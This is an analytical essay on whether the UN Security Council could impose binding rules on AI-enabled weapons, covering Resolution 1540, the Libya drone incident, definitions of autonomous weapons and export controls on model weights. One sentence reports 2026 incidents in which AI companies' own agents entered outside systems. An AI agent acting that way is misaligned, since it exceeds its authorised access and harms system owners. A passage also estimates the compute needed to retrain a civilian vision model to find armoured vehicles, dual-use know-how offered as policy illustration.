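Their main complaint was about consent. States normally take on duties by signing and ratifying treaties, and Cuba and Indonesia argued that the Council should not impose them any other way. India made the same point before the vote, when Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, objected that the Council was taking on "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter had not given it. He added that India would not accept outside norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with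 its constitution, interests or sovereignty.

Talmon replies that UN members did consent, because in Article 25 of the Charter they agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. This is a good legal answer, but it is less convincing as an account of what governments thought they were agreeing to. Algeria, then an elected member of the Council, said that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate for the international community, but backed the resolution as an exceptional step because the threat was grave and urgent and no binding rules covered it.

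Pakistan's ambassador argued that a Council in which five nuclear-armed states can veto any action was the wrong body to oversee non-proliferation. Talmon thinks this objection goes too far, because the same unrepresentative Council can authorise a war, and a rule about bank accounts hardly needs more democratic legitimacy than that. He is right about the law, but the objection would be stronger for AI. American and Chinese companies make the leading models, so two permanent members would be writing rules for a technology in which they lead, and either could later veto any change.

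Pakistan and Cuba also worried that a government might treat a resolution under Chapter VII as permission to attack a country it accused of proliferation. Iraq had been invaded only a year earlier. The American representative told the Security Council that the draft was not about enforcement, and that its sponsors had invoked Chapter VII to show how seriously the Council took the threat and to make the requirements binding. Brazil and Algeria doubted that Chapter VII was needed at all, because Article 25 already makes the Council's decisions binding. Sponsors of a resolution on AI might like the idea of leaving out Chapter VII, but that would make the legal basis less certain. Talmon, for example, considers Chapter VII the only relevant source of power for duties of this kind.

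The resolution passed despite these objections. India generally supported it. Pakistan voted for it after the sponsors had revised the draft three times, and stated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, from the Pakistan Mission to the UN. The sponsors had assured Pakistan that the text would only fill a gap in the law and would let each state decide the content of its own legislation.

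Wang oddly concludes from this history that the Council has gained no legislative power, yet accepts that Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are binding. The distinction makes little difference to a government that has to comply with them, but it matters for the next resolution, because governments that accepted two exceptions have not necessarily accepted a general power. Switzerland told the Security Council that it could accept the Council's taking a legislative role only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need. Nearly everyone in 2004 agreed that such a need existed, but the sponsors of a resolution on AI could not count on similar agreement.

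### Limits on a resolution about AI

Even Talmon thinks the Council can legislate only on the maintenance of peace, and that each general duty it imposes must have a genuine connection with it. The Council may regulate payments connected with terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, for instance, but not financial transactions in general. By the same reasoning, it could not regulate AI training in general. Nicolini's "standards for data access and model training with military implications" would have to be much narrower, because they could cover nearly any capable model.

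Talmon also regards Council legislation as emergency legislation, which is lawful only where treaties and customary law are too slow or too weak to deal with the threat. The rules need not be temporary, although Switzerland and several other states wanted them to be. They must be proportionate, but Talmon admits that this test constrains the Council little, since the Council judges its own measures and only a manifestly excessive burden would breach the Charter. South Africa's representative gave an example of a possible burden, warning that the draft of Resolution 1540 could affect hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres because they use dual-use materials. Rules on dual-use software would reach all of these places and most ordinary offices.

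Article 26 of the Charter is a more serious obstacle. It makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to UN members, who may reject them. Talmon concludes that the Council cannot ban all states from developing, making or possessing a type of weapon. The Council can disarm a single state whose conduct threatens peace, as it did with Iraq in 1991. Ahlström cites a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that states are bound only by limits on armaments that they have accepted.

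Resolution 1540 largely avoids this problem because its prohibitions concern non-state actors. A resolution that kept AI-guided weapons from armed groups could avoid it in the same way. But Nicolini also wants norms for human oversight. If these norms limited which autonomous weapons armies may build, they would regulate armaments in the sense Talmon describes. Szasz and a few other lawyers read the Charter differently, so the point is not settled. A sponsor who wanted to avoid a legal fight would word these norms as recommendations.

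The same problem affects her proposal for new definitions of "threat". She lists autonomous targeting systems, AI-enabled cyber weapons, algorithms that support decisions in combat, AI-directed drone swarms and private companies' military AI platforms. These are all types of equipment that Council members' own armed forces are among the most likely to use. If the Council found that such systems were a threat no matter who held them, its members' own arsenals would be a threat too. It would have to limit the finding to something narrower, such as terrorists acquiring these systems.

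In 2004, India's ambassador warned against "applying traditionally understood categories of arms control in novel areas" where definitions are not well established, because states would interpret the same duty in different ways. This warning applies even more to AI. He also complained that export controls on sensitive technology had often kept it from responsible countries. Governments that hope to build their own AI industries would very likely say the same about controls on software and computing power.

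The procedural limit is the easiest to meet. Talmon argues that when the Council legislates for all states, every UN member state has a right to take part in the debate, though not to vote. He takes the principle from the ambassador of the Philippines, who said that "those who are bound should be heard."

### How much evidence the Council needed in 2004

The Charter sets no standard of proof for a threat to the peace, but Resolution 1540 offers a comparison. When the Council adopted it, no terrorist group had ever possessed a nuclear weapon. But the sect Aum Shinrikyo had attacked people in Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995, and the exposure of the Khan network had shown that private dealers were selling nuclear technology. Singapore's ambassador also cited a man whom police in Thailand had caught in 2003 trying to sell radioactive caesium that could have been used in a "dirty bomb".

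Pakistan replied that the threat might be real but was "not imminent", and so was not a threat to peace within the meaning of Article 39. The Council did not accept this, and the wording of Article 39 does not require imminence. Three things together persuaded the other members: the possible harm was enormous, some groups wanted to cause it, and a few cases showed it was feasible. By that standard, supporters of a resolution on AI need not wait for a catastrophe, but they must show that armed groups or criminals are obtaining something dangerous through AI and that existing Council decisions do not already deal with it.

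### What happened in Libya

Nicolini bases her case on an attack in Libya in 2020. The evidence comes from a short passage in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a report to the UN Security Council by independent investigators. The passage concerns a March 2020 offensive near Tripoli, in which forces supporting the UN-recognised Government of National Accord drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled much of eastern Libya.

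*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a casebook entry from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints a news article that includes the report's key sentences. The Panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It attributed these attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

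The Panel's passage supports less than many later accounts have claimed. It lists remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous munitions in the same sentence, joined by "or", so it does not establish which weapon struck which convoy. Its remark about programming describes what the munitions could do, and gives no details of an attack in which one chose a target alone. According to the article in the ICRC casebook, the Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that dives into its target. It can steer itself by machine vision, but a person can also fly it by hand, so an operator could have picked every target that day.

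The Panel also reported that drones of both kinds had continually harassed Haftar's forces, which suffered significant casualties. The Panel did not state for certain that an autonomous system had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM, the Turkish manufacturer, denied that the Kargu-2 could carry out autonomous strikes. A manufacturer's denial is weak evidence on its own, but nothing in the Panel's passage refutes it. Nicolini mentions that the incident is contested but writes as if it were settled that the drone "engaged targets without human oversight".

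She also appears to be wrong about who used it. Nicolini names "a non-state actor, namely Libyan militias", and concludes that a state-made AI weapon had spread to non-state groups. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the West Point military academy, identifies the attackers as forces affiliated with the Government of National Accord, with Turkish military support. Some may well have been militiamen, but they would not be non-state actors if they fought under the government's authority. On the available evidence, this is mainly a case of one government arming another's forces.

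Libya has been under a UN arms embargo since 2011, so sending armed drones to either side without the Council's permission already breached a binding decision, whether or not the drones used AI. Nicolini herself says the embargo had little effect. UN experts documented open violations by several states. The European Union's naval operation could not monitor the land and air routes that carried most of the weapons, and smugglers later disguised drone parts as wind turbine equipment.

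The incident therefore fell outside Resolution 1540, but other existing Council rules covered it. In Libya, several governments were willing to break an embargo, and nobody stopped them. A new resolution would depend on the same governments for enforcement.

### AI and biological weapons

AI misuse could do the greatest harm in biology, where the Council would also have the least to prove. In 2004 it declared the proliferation of biological weapons a threat to peace, with no exception for particular tools. That finding would already cover a group that used an AI model to make a pathogen, so the Council would need to decide only whether new duties were urgent and proportionate.

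The best direct evidence on that question is a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or determined, which would distort a simple comparison. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they completed the core tasks.

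This trial is much better evidence than a written test, because a model can answer questions about a procedure correctly and a beginner using it can still ruin the cell culture. It counts against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn an untrained person into a weapon maker. It does not show that AI help had no effect, because a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, particularly if the tasks are so hard that few people in either group finish them. The trial also left out trained biologists, who may gain more from advice because they already have the practical skills.

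The models have also improved since then. The AI company Anthropic has treated a more recent model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with known types of these weapons.

The trial by Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do, whereas Anthropic assessed what its own model might enable, partly so that it could put safeguards in place early. A developer's caution is a good reason to investigate further, but it can't replace another trial with current models. If a new trial found a large effect, the Council would have a stronger case for urgent duties than it had for much of Resolution 1540. Without such a finding, the case rests on how bad the harm would be if the developers' concern is justified, and that may be enough for a narrow rule on the most capable biological models.

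Because Nicolini sets this subject aside, she cannot rely on the one finding the Council has already made, and her proposal is harder to justify legally than it needs to be.

### Criminals, armed groups and the companies' own agents

The Council's earlier decisions help only partly with attacks that use ordinary explosives or computer code. In Resolution 1373, the Council treated international terrorism as a threat to peace and obliged states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. That duty already applies to AI-guided drones, because they are weapons. It does not cover things that are not weapons when someone acquires them, such as a general vision model or rented computing time, or users who are not terrorists.

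The public evidence on drones is thin. Nicolini writes that non-state groups increasingly obtain commercial drones with AI, but the Kargu-2 is the only battlefield case she examines. Armed groups in several regions drop explosives from commercial drones, but that alone does not show that AI finds the targets, since a drone with a human pilot can be just as deadly. Recovered drones with targeting software would support her argument far more than the observation that such software is becoming cheaper.

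The evidence for cybercrime is better. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort money from them. The agent did much of the technical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen files, and helped write the ransom demands. A non-state actor thus used AI to do what would once have required a team. Nicolini also claims that AI tools have featured in attacks on defence networks in the Middle East and North Africa, but this claim is much weaker because she doesn't name an attack or an attacker.

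Even so, extortion is a crime that police can pursue under existing law, and its link with the use of force is remote. A finding under Article 39 would be easier to defend if it covered attacks on power stations, hospitals or air traffic control that could kill people or lead one state to retaliate against another.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty targets worldwide and had broken into a few. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If the attribution is correct, the hackers were acting for a government, and a resolution that used the 2004 definition of non-state actors would probably not cover them. Any finding broad enough to include them would implicate China, which could veto it as a permanent member.

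A text modelled on Resolution 1540 would not cover the 2026 incidents in which AI companies' own agents entered outside systems, because those incidents happened without a malicious non-state actor.

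## Defining an AI-enabled weapon

A resolution could find in fairly general terms that AI misuse threatens peace, but a duty to keep AI-enabled weapons away from armed groups would need a precise definition, because exporters, police and judges would have to know what it covers. Nicolini's definition is too broad for this because it includes a great deal of civilian software, yet it arguably leaves out some weapons that have chosen their own targets for decades. In September 2026, governments at the UN talks in Geneva agreed on a much narrower description of autonomous weapons. It would be a better starting point for a resolution, but it omits most of the tools that concern her.

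### Nicolini's definition

Nicolini defines an AI-enabled weapon as any system, platform or weapon in which AI or machine learning supports, enhances or carries out a critical targeting, navigation, surveillance, analytical or operational function. She wrote this for her own study, not as a draft for diplomats, but it is the only definition she offers, and the proposed resolution would begin with one.

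The phrase "system, platform, or weapon" is too broad because it can cover things that are not weapons. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) finds that military lawyers generally use "weapon system" more narrowly, to mean a weapon and the parts it directly needs to work, such as a launcher or a sensor.

Of the five functions, only targeting is specific to fighting. Missiles and delivery vans both use navigation, and armies and shops both use surveillance cameras. An analytical function could be anything that draws conclusions from data, and "operational" could cover any other function. Nicolini does not explain what a function must be critical to, so the word "critical" does not clearly narrow the list. Her list also includes navigation, although the Red Cross brought the idea of "critical functions" into the Geneva talks to separate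 selecting and attacking targets from functions like navigation that raise fewer legal concerns.

The combination of "analytical" and "supported" does the most to make the definition too broad. If an army uses a program to predict which trucks will soon need new parts, that program is an AI-enabled weapon, because the analysis is critical (the trucks may break down without it) and machine learning supports it. So is mapping software that traces roads and buildings in satellite photographs, even though delivery companies and aid agencies buy the same product. The definition does not require a military user, so read literally, it could also cover software that helps a hospital read X-rays. A judge would probably exclude the hospital software because the term itself contains the word "weapon", but that argument is much weaker for the army's truck program or the mapping software.

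The definition is broad partly by design. Nicolini argues that AI need not be the weapon itself, because it can be added to a conventional system to make it more capable. Her examples include battlefield-management systems, hacking tools and targeting models. This is a reasonable description of modern war, since an army may gain more from faster analysis than from a more advanced missile. But a prohibition based on this definition would cover almost all new military equipment.

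The definition may also be too narrow, because it depends on AI. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980 and is used by more than twenty other countries, uses radar to find, track and fire on incoming missiles without an operator's input during the engagement. The UN disarmament office, quoted in European Security & Defence's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2024), points out that autonomous weapons do not need AI to function. Nicolini describes AI as software for tasks that typically require human cognitive abilities, such as recognising patterns, so Phalanx arguably qualifies. The definition does not settle the question, and this ambiguity will cause trouble with newer weapons.

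### Automated and autonomous systems

Nicolini distinguishes automated systems, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which use AI to perceive their surroundings and respond. Her examples are a missile that flies to GPS coordinates and a loitering munition that uses onboard AI to identify and attack a target.

The Israeli Harpy is harder to classify than those two cases. Its operators launch this loitering munition into a chosen area, where it searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human approval. The comparison follows a fixed rule, so under Nicolini's distinction the Harpy looks automated. But no person chose the particular radar it destroys, which is why Sari treats it as a genuine case of target selection by a machine.

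The better test is which decisions the operator leaves to the system. A missile flying to coordinates does not choose its target, however sophisticated its software. According to Sari, a landmine does not choose its target either, because it only reacts to whoever steps on it. This test still leaves room for dispute. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the Geneva talks that Phalanx detects targets but does not select them by its own reasoning.

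### Three narrower definitions

The US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and the Geneva talks all define autonomous weapons by what they do to a target.

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, covers a weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. The wording has barely changed since 2012, when the directive referred to a "human operator", according to Air University's *So just what is a killer robot*. The directive classes a weapon separately, as semi-autonomous, if it is intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

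The Red Cross definition similarly covers weapon systems that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. Neither definition mentions AI or requires that anyone die, so a drone that finds and attacks empty tanks on its own counts under both.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and booby-traps. The expert group's report of September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable" of identifying a target, selecting it, and engaging it "in a way that results in loss of life", all without an operator stepping in. Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that some of this wording is broader than it looks.

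Earlier drafts had required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have qualified, because the battery can fire without it. The two might still be "operating together", as the new phrase has it. The chair of the talks said the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. He notes that in a network where any of several sensors might find the target, it may be impossible to say in advance which machines make up the weapon. On that reading, the Geneva text could end up with the same problem as Nicolini's.

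The word "capable" also widens the text, but this is an advantage in a non-proliferation rule because a ban on possession has to apply before anyone uses the weapon. A loitering munition that can find and attack targets on its own should not become legal just because its owner promises to control it manually. However, a software update can add this capability to a lawful drone overnight.

The reference to loss of life could instead narrow the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, stated that a system still counted if someone could use it merely to damage objects or cause injury. The September description requires that the system be able to cause loss of life. Most armed drones would meet this condition, but a small one that could only short-circuit electrical equipment might not, even though an attack on a power station is among the better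 candidates for a Council finding.

### Recommending a target and attacking it

A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations to a person. In targeting, it might rank buildings by how likely they are to contain fighters, and an officer would then decide which to strike. All three narrower definitions exclude such a system because it does not apply force. SIPRI notes that an earlier draft of the Geneva text would not have covered AI decision support of the kind Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

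Nicolini reports the same distinction from a Security Council debate and agrees that the two kinds of system differ sharply, both legally and morally. But the word "supported" in her definition puts them in a single category. The Geneva negotiators' August 2024 draft had a similar clause, covering systems that could identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks", but they had removed it by November.

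There is a case for putting it back. A person who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds may not be judging them at all. In November 2026 the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned the Security Council that decision-support systems could generate unlawful targeting decisions on a large scale, according to Deeb's *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (2026). At the same meeting the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that non-state armed groups could obtain AI capabilities ranging from intelligence gathering to target selection, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Much of what he described would fall outside the Geneva text.

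### Six items under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to six items. "Read literally" marks results that a sensible court might avoid.

| Item | Nicolini | Geneva text, September 2026 | Red Cross | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS-guided missile | Only if AI improves its guidance | No | No | No |
| Loitering munition with image recognition | Yes | Yes, if it can choose and kill without an operator | Yes, if it chooses the target | Yes, if it can choose the target |
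| Targeting recommendation system | Yes | Not alone, but possibly as part of a network that attacks without an operator | No | No |
| Civilian drone with object detection | Yes, read literally | No, unless someone arms it and it can attack alone | No, with the same exception | No, with the same exception |
| General chatbot | Yes, read literally | No | No | No |
| AI hacking tool | Yes, if it is for breaking into systems | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

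The narrower definitions give nearly the same answers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a common text. The answer for the hacking tool is "probably not" because engaging a target is usually understood to mean directing violence at a person or object. A program that made a turbine tear itself apart would be a borderline case, but one that steals hospital files would fall outside that meaning.

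The public evidence of criminal misuse is strongest for the hacking tool. A resolution using the Geneva definition would be much clearer than one using Nicolini's, but it would not cover the extortion case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Nicolini's definition would cover that case, along with the chatbot and the civilian drone.

### Four ways to draft the definition

Drafters could define the weapon by its function, as the three narrower definitions do. This works for finished weapons, because an inspector can test whether a drone attacks without a command. It misses the parts before assembly, because a vision model that recognises armoured vehicles cannot attack anything until someone connects it to a weapon. It can also cover weapons that few governments want to restrict, such as a ship's defence against missiles. In March 2026 some delegations in Geneva complained that the draft might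 cover existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles. A later draft excluded systems when the people carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". That helps, though it is unclear whether "every tank in this valley" is a specific group.

Defining an AI-enabled weapon by its designed purpose would protect makers of civilian drones and chatbots. Resolution 1540 defines delivery systems this way, with the words "specially designed". An AI definition would have the same weakness, because an armed group can adapt a farm drone and a supplier can describe almost any image-recognition model as a civilian product. The definition would also apply to some people who build weapons for good reasons, such as a laboratory that tests defences for a government. The laboratory would need an exception similar to the one in the December 2025 draft in Geneva, which let states keep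 small numbers of otherwise unlawful autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

A definition by effect would classify something as a weapon based on the harm it causes, such as deaths or the loss of a city's electricity. An advantage is that it would treat a hacked power station and a bombed one alike. But export control has to act before the harm occurs, so the definition would have to include anything that could cause such harm. That would cover nearly everything, including self-driving cars, which can kill a pedestrian without human intervention. Drafters would have to add intent, which a licensing officer usually cannot determine from the software.

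With an updated list, officials would name the controlled items and revise the entries as technology changed. A list gives exporters the clearest answer of the four, but it misses whatever appeared after the last revision, and a developer may be able to avoid control by modifying a model slightly. Old entries would wrongly restrict products that have since become ordinary. Each revision would also require agreement. If a Council committee made the revisions under the 1540 committee's no-objection procedure, one member could keep an item off the list indefinitely.

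The most workable approach would probably define weapons by function for the prohibition and use a list for trade controls. States would forbid non-state actors from making or possessing weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, and would separately list the components and software that need an export licence. Hacking tools would need their own provision, because a definition broad enough to cover both a drone and a password-stealing program gives a court little guidance on either.

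### The precision a criminal law needs

If the new resolution copied the prohibition in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540, which extends to accomplices and financiers, whether someone goes to prison could depend on the definition of "AI-enabled weapon". Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids courts to convict anyone of an act that was not a crime at the time. Courts commonly infer from this that the law must be clear enough for people to know beforehand what it forbids. A mapping company, its investors and the engineer who maintains its servers would all need to know whether its software was a weapon.

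Governments can tolerate more vagueness in a political declaration because each government applies the text to its own forces and faces little more than criticism if others disagree. The characterization in the December 2025 draft was explicitly open to later modification, including the possible exclusion of some types of system. That flexibility is sensible in a negotiation, but in a criminal code it would leave defendants unsure what the law covers.

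Differences between national laws would also weaken cooperation. Many extradition treaties apply only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, so a supplier could shelter in a state with a narrower definition. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, which left each government to decide what the term covered. A vague term in a resolution on AI would likewise let each government decide which software to control.

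Requiring intent would solve part of the problem. A law against knowingly supplying an armed group with targeting software would not apply to the honest mapmaker, even if it defined the software loosely. But export controls also apply to honest sellers, who need to know which products require a licence even when they have no reason to suspect the buyer.

### The Geneva talks after November 2026

The Geneva group began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), its member states told it in 2023 to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group therefore had to agree on the substance before deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

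The definition changed repeatedly. The draft of November 2024 covered systems that identify "and/or" select a target and then engage it. In May 2025 "identify" disappeared, because the chair thought selection already included it. It came back that December, after some states argued that the two were separate steps. The connecting words matter because it is easier to keep a system outside a definition that requires all three functions than outside one that requires only two. Sari counts at least five meanings of "identify" in the debates, from detecting an object to judging that it is a lawful target. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition among the main disagreements.

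Less than a year later, 128 countries accepted one, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia had first forced the removal of safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

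The treaty's review conference took up that question in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour of a binding instrument by the conference's midpoint. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Supporters first accepted a "protocol" instead of a "framework protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30 a.m. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on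 autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

Løvold describes last-night arguments about binding force and new prohibitions, but mentions no renewed fight over the definition. This suggests that governments can agree on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, at least while it imposes no obligations on them. In a commentary subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiation. They would return sooner in the Council, where the same definition could determine who goes to prison and which exports need a licence.

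The Geneva negotiations offer little encouragement for defining the wider category of AI-enabled weapons. Negotiators dropped the clause on supporting systems within about ten weeks and never tried to define hacking tools or battlefield software. A sponsor in the Council could reasonably use the Geneva description to ban autonomous weapons held by armed groups, but would have to negotiate the rest of Nicolini's list almost from the beginning.

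## Controlling the transfer of software, algorithms and model weights

A non-proliferation rule has to specify what people may not pass on, even if states agree on what counts as an AI-enabled weapon. Nicolini wants states to "regulate dual-use software and algorithms". Those are the two hardest things to control, and the phrase omits the easiest, a file of trained weights that its developer has kept private. Governments have been trying to license software of this general kind since 2013, and their record suggests that a global rule could work for a small number of unpublished models and very little else.

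### Algorithms, software and weights

An algorithm is a method, such as the convolutional neural network, a standard way to recognise objects in photographs. It slides small filters across an image and learns which patterns of edges and textures go with which object. Textbooks explain it, and a competent programmer can write a version from the description. A government can't withdraw a method once it has been published, though it can punish an employee who gives away a secret one.

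Software carries out an algorithm. A state can require a licence to transfer a specialised program if the seller has kept the code private. Requiring one for the general-purpose libraries that developers use for training would achieve little, because anyone can download them and many people already have.

Model weights are much harder to recreate than software or algorithms, because someone who has both would still have to repeat the training. Few companies can do that for the most advanced models, and those that keep their weights private have commercial reasons to guard them. A licensing office can therefore find out who holds the weights and ask where they are going, at least until someone publishes or steals them.

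Most customers of the leading AI companies never receive the software, algorithms or model weights. They use a hosted model, sending questions over the internet to the company's servers, which keep the weights and return answers. Whether this counts as a transfer became an urgent legal question in June 2026.

### How a licensing office judges an export

An exporter normally first checks whether its product is on the national control list. If it is, the exporter applies for a licence. If it is not, the exporter may still need one under a catch-all clause, for example when it knows that the buyer is working on weapons. The licensing office then weighs the four factors Kim gives in *Artificial Intelligence*: item, destination, end use and end user. Usually no single factor decides the matter.

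Corrosion-resistant pumps sold to a paint factory abroad could also be used to move the ingredients of nerve agents. The export licensing office first compares the pump's lining and flow rate with the figures on the control list. An AI model can't be checked this way, because its abilities emerge only in testing and the buyer can change them. Kim calls AI a "horizontal technology" because developers can build it into products in almost any industry, so a list entry broad enough to cover the dangerous uses will usually cover ordinary ones too.

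Customs officers can open a crate of pumps at a port, but someone can email a model abroad, or a foreign colleague can copy it without leaving the building. Kim concludes that authorities would have to look at dealings between people of different nationalities, including scientific collaboration, as well as at goods crossing borders.

The factory signs a statement of end use, which the office can check against the facts. A small paint factory, for example, doesn't need 200 pumps. Inspectors can also visit a year later and read the serial numbers. Governments have long licensed blueprints and technical advice as well as goods, so the R Street Institute, an American think tank, goes too far in arguing that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. But it is right about inspections, because a copied file has no serial number of its own.

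Finally, the office checks the end user against lists of banned companies and looks into who owns it. This works about as well for software as for pumps, but only for the first buyer. An inspector will notice if a factory has resold its pumps, but will find nothing missing if it has passed on a model, because the factory keeps its own copy.

### A civilian model retrained for military use

Kim illustrates a weak end-use statement with object-detection software for civilian drones. Suppose a company has trained a model to find cars, lorries and people in aerial photographs, and a surveying firm abroad wants to buy it to count traffic. The item is ordinary, the destination country is friendly, and the firm is not on a blacklist. The licensing office approves the sale or, more likely, tells the company it does not need a licence.

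The buyer then collects 2,000 pictures of armoured vehicles from news footage and marks the vehicle in each. Much of the model already responds to edges, wheels and metal surfaces, so the buyer can leave that part alone and retrain mainly the final layers, which attach names to shapes. If training on one picture takes $3 \times 10^{11}$ operations and the buyer goes through the whole set 100 times, the total is:

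$$3 \times 10^{11} \times 2{,}000 \times 100 = 6 \times 10^{16}$$

A graphics card that sustains $10^{13}$ operations per second would finish the job in an hour and forty minutes. These figures are illustrative, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without making the job difficult. The buyer also doesn't need the photographs the company used to train the original model.

An honest surveyor and a weapon builder would ask for the same file and give the same reason, so an applicant's statement of purpose does little to help the licensing office tell them apart. If the model is later found in an armed drone, prosecutors may have grounds for a case, because a false statement can be an offence and a licence can forbid military retraining.

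Kim's conclusion goes slightly further than his evidence. The infrared study involved a new kind of image, and Kim extrapolates from it to military targets. This is a safe extrapolation, because teaching a model to recognise new objects is one of the most common reasons for fine-tuning. But the buyer must still connect the model to a drone's flight controls and make it work through smoke and camouflage, and an export office is more likely to notice some of the equipment needed for that.

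### Wassenaar, Washington and Brussels

The best-known attempt to control software by its function came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on voluntary export control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013, after reports that companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, its members added controls connected with "intrusion software". Roughly, they defined this as software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or make the machine run instructions from outside. The controls applied to the products used to create, deliver and operate such software, and to the technology for developing it.

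Security researchers do much of the same work to get flaws fixed. To prove that a flaw is real, they often write code that exploits it, then explain the code to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under the 2013 wording, that explanation could require a licence. When the US government proposed its own version of the rule in 2015, researchers and companies objected so strongly that the government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted exchanges of technology for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, and narrowed the wording on operating the tools.

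Correcting a definition written by a few dozen fairly like-minded governments took four years. A Council resolution with the same mistake would bind every state until it was corrected, and a single permanent member could veto the correction. Nicolini instead concludes from Wassenaar that its lists handle hardware better than software and do not cover AI algorithms. That is fair, but the experience with intrusion software suggests that adding algorithms would make things worse.

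The United States ran into a similar problem in January 2020, when it imposed an interim control on software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. One criterion was that the software trained a deep convolutional neural network to find an object from examples of what the object did and did not look like. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that this merely described how such a network is trained. They were right about the criterion, but the rule as a whole was narrower, because it applied only to software that was specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial images and had several other features. This narrowness also meant that a developer could avoid the control by leaving out one of the required features.

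The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 is better suited to intangible transfers. It treats sending software abroad electronically, or making it available online to people outside the EU, as an export. Its catch-all clauses require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows it is meant for uses such as weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. They also apply if an authority informs the exporter of such a risk. These clauses could cover a drone company's vision model, which no list mentions.

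However, the catch-all clauses depend on what someone knows about the buyer, and the surveying firm in Kim's example would raise no suspicion. The regulation also exempts listed software that is already in the public domain. Nicolini criticises it for failing to govern open-source models and for uneven application across member states. Uneven application is hard to avoid when national offices make the decisions, and a Council resolution would leave those decisions to about 190 governments.

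### The American control on model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added trained weights to a control list. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the new entry covers closed-weight models (those whose developers have not released the weights) trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example was trained with about a sixteenth as many.

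The computing threshold was a much clearer test than the one for geospatial software. A company knows roughly how much computing it has used and does not have to guess what a buyer might do. But the amount of computing is only a stand-in for danger. A small model that designs proteins could fall far below the threshold and still be more useful to someone making a toxin than a huge chatbot. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computing, so a fixed threshold misses more models each year.

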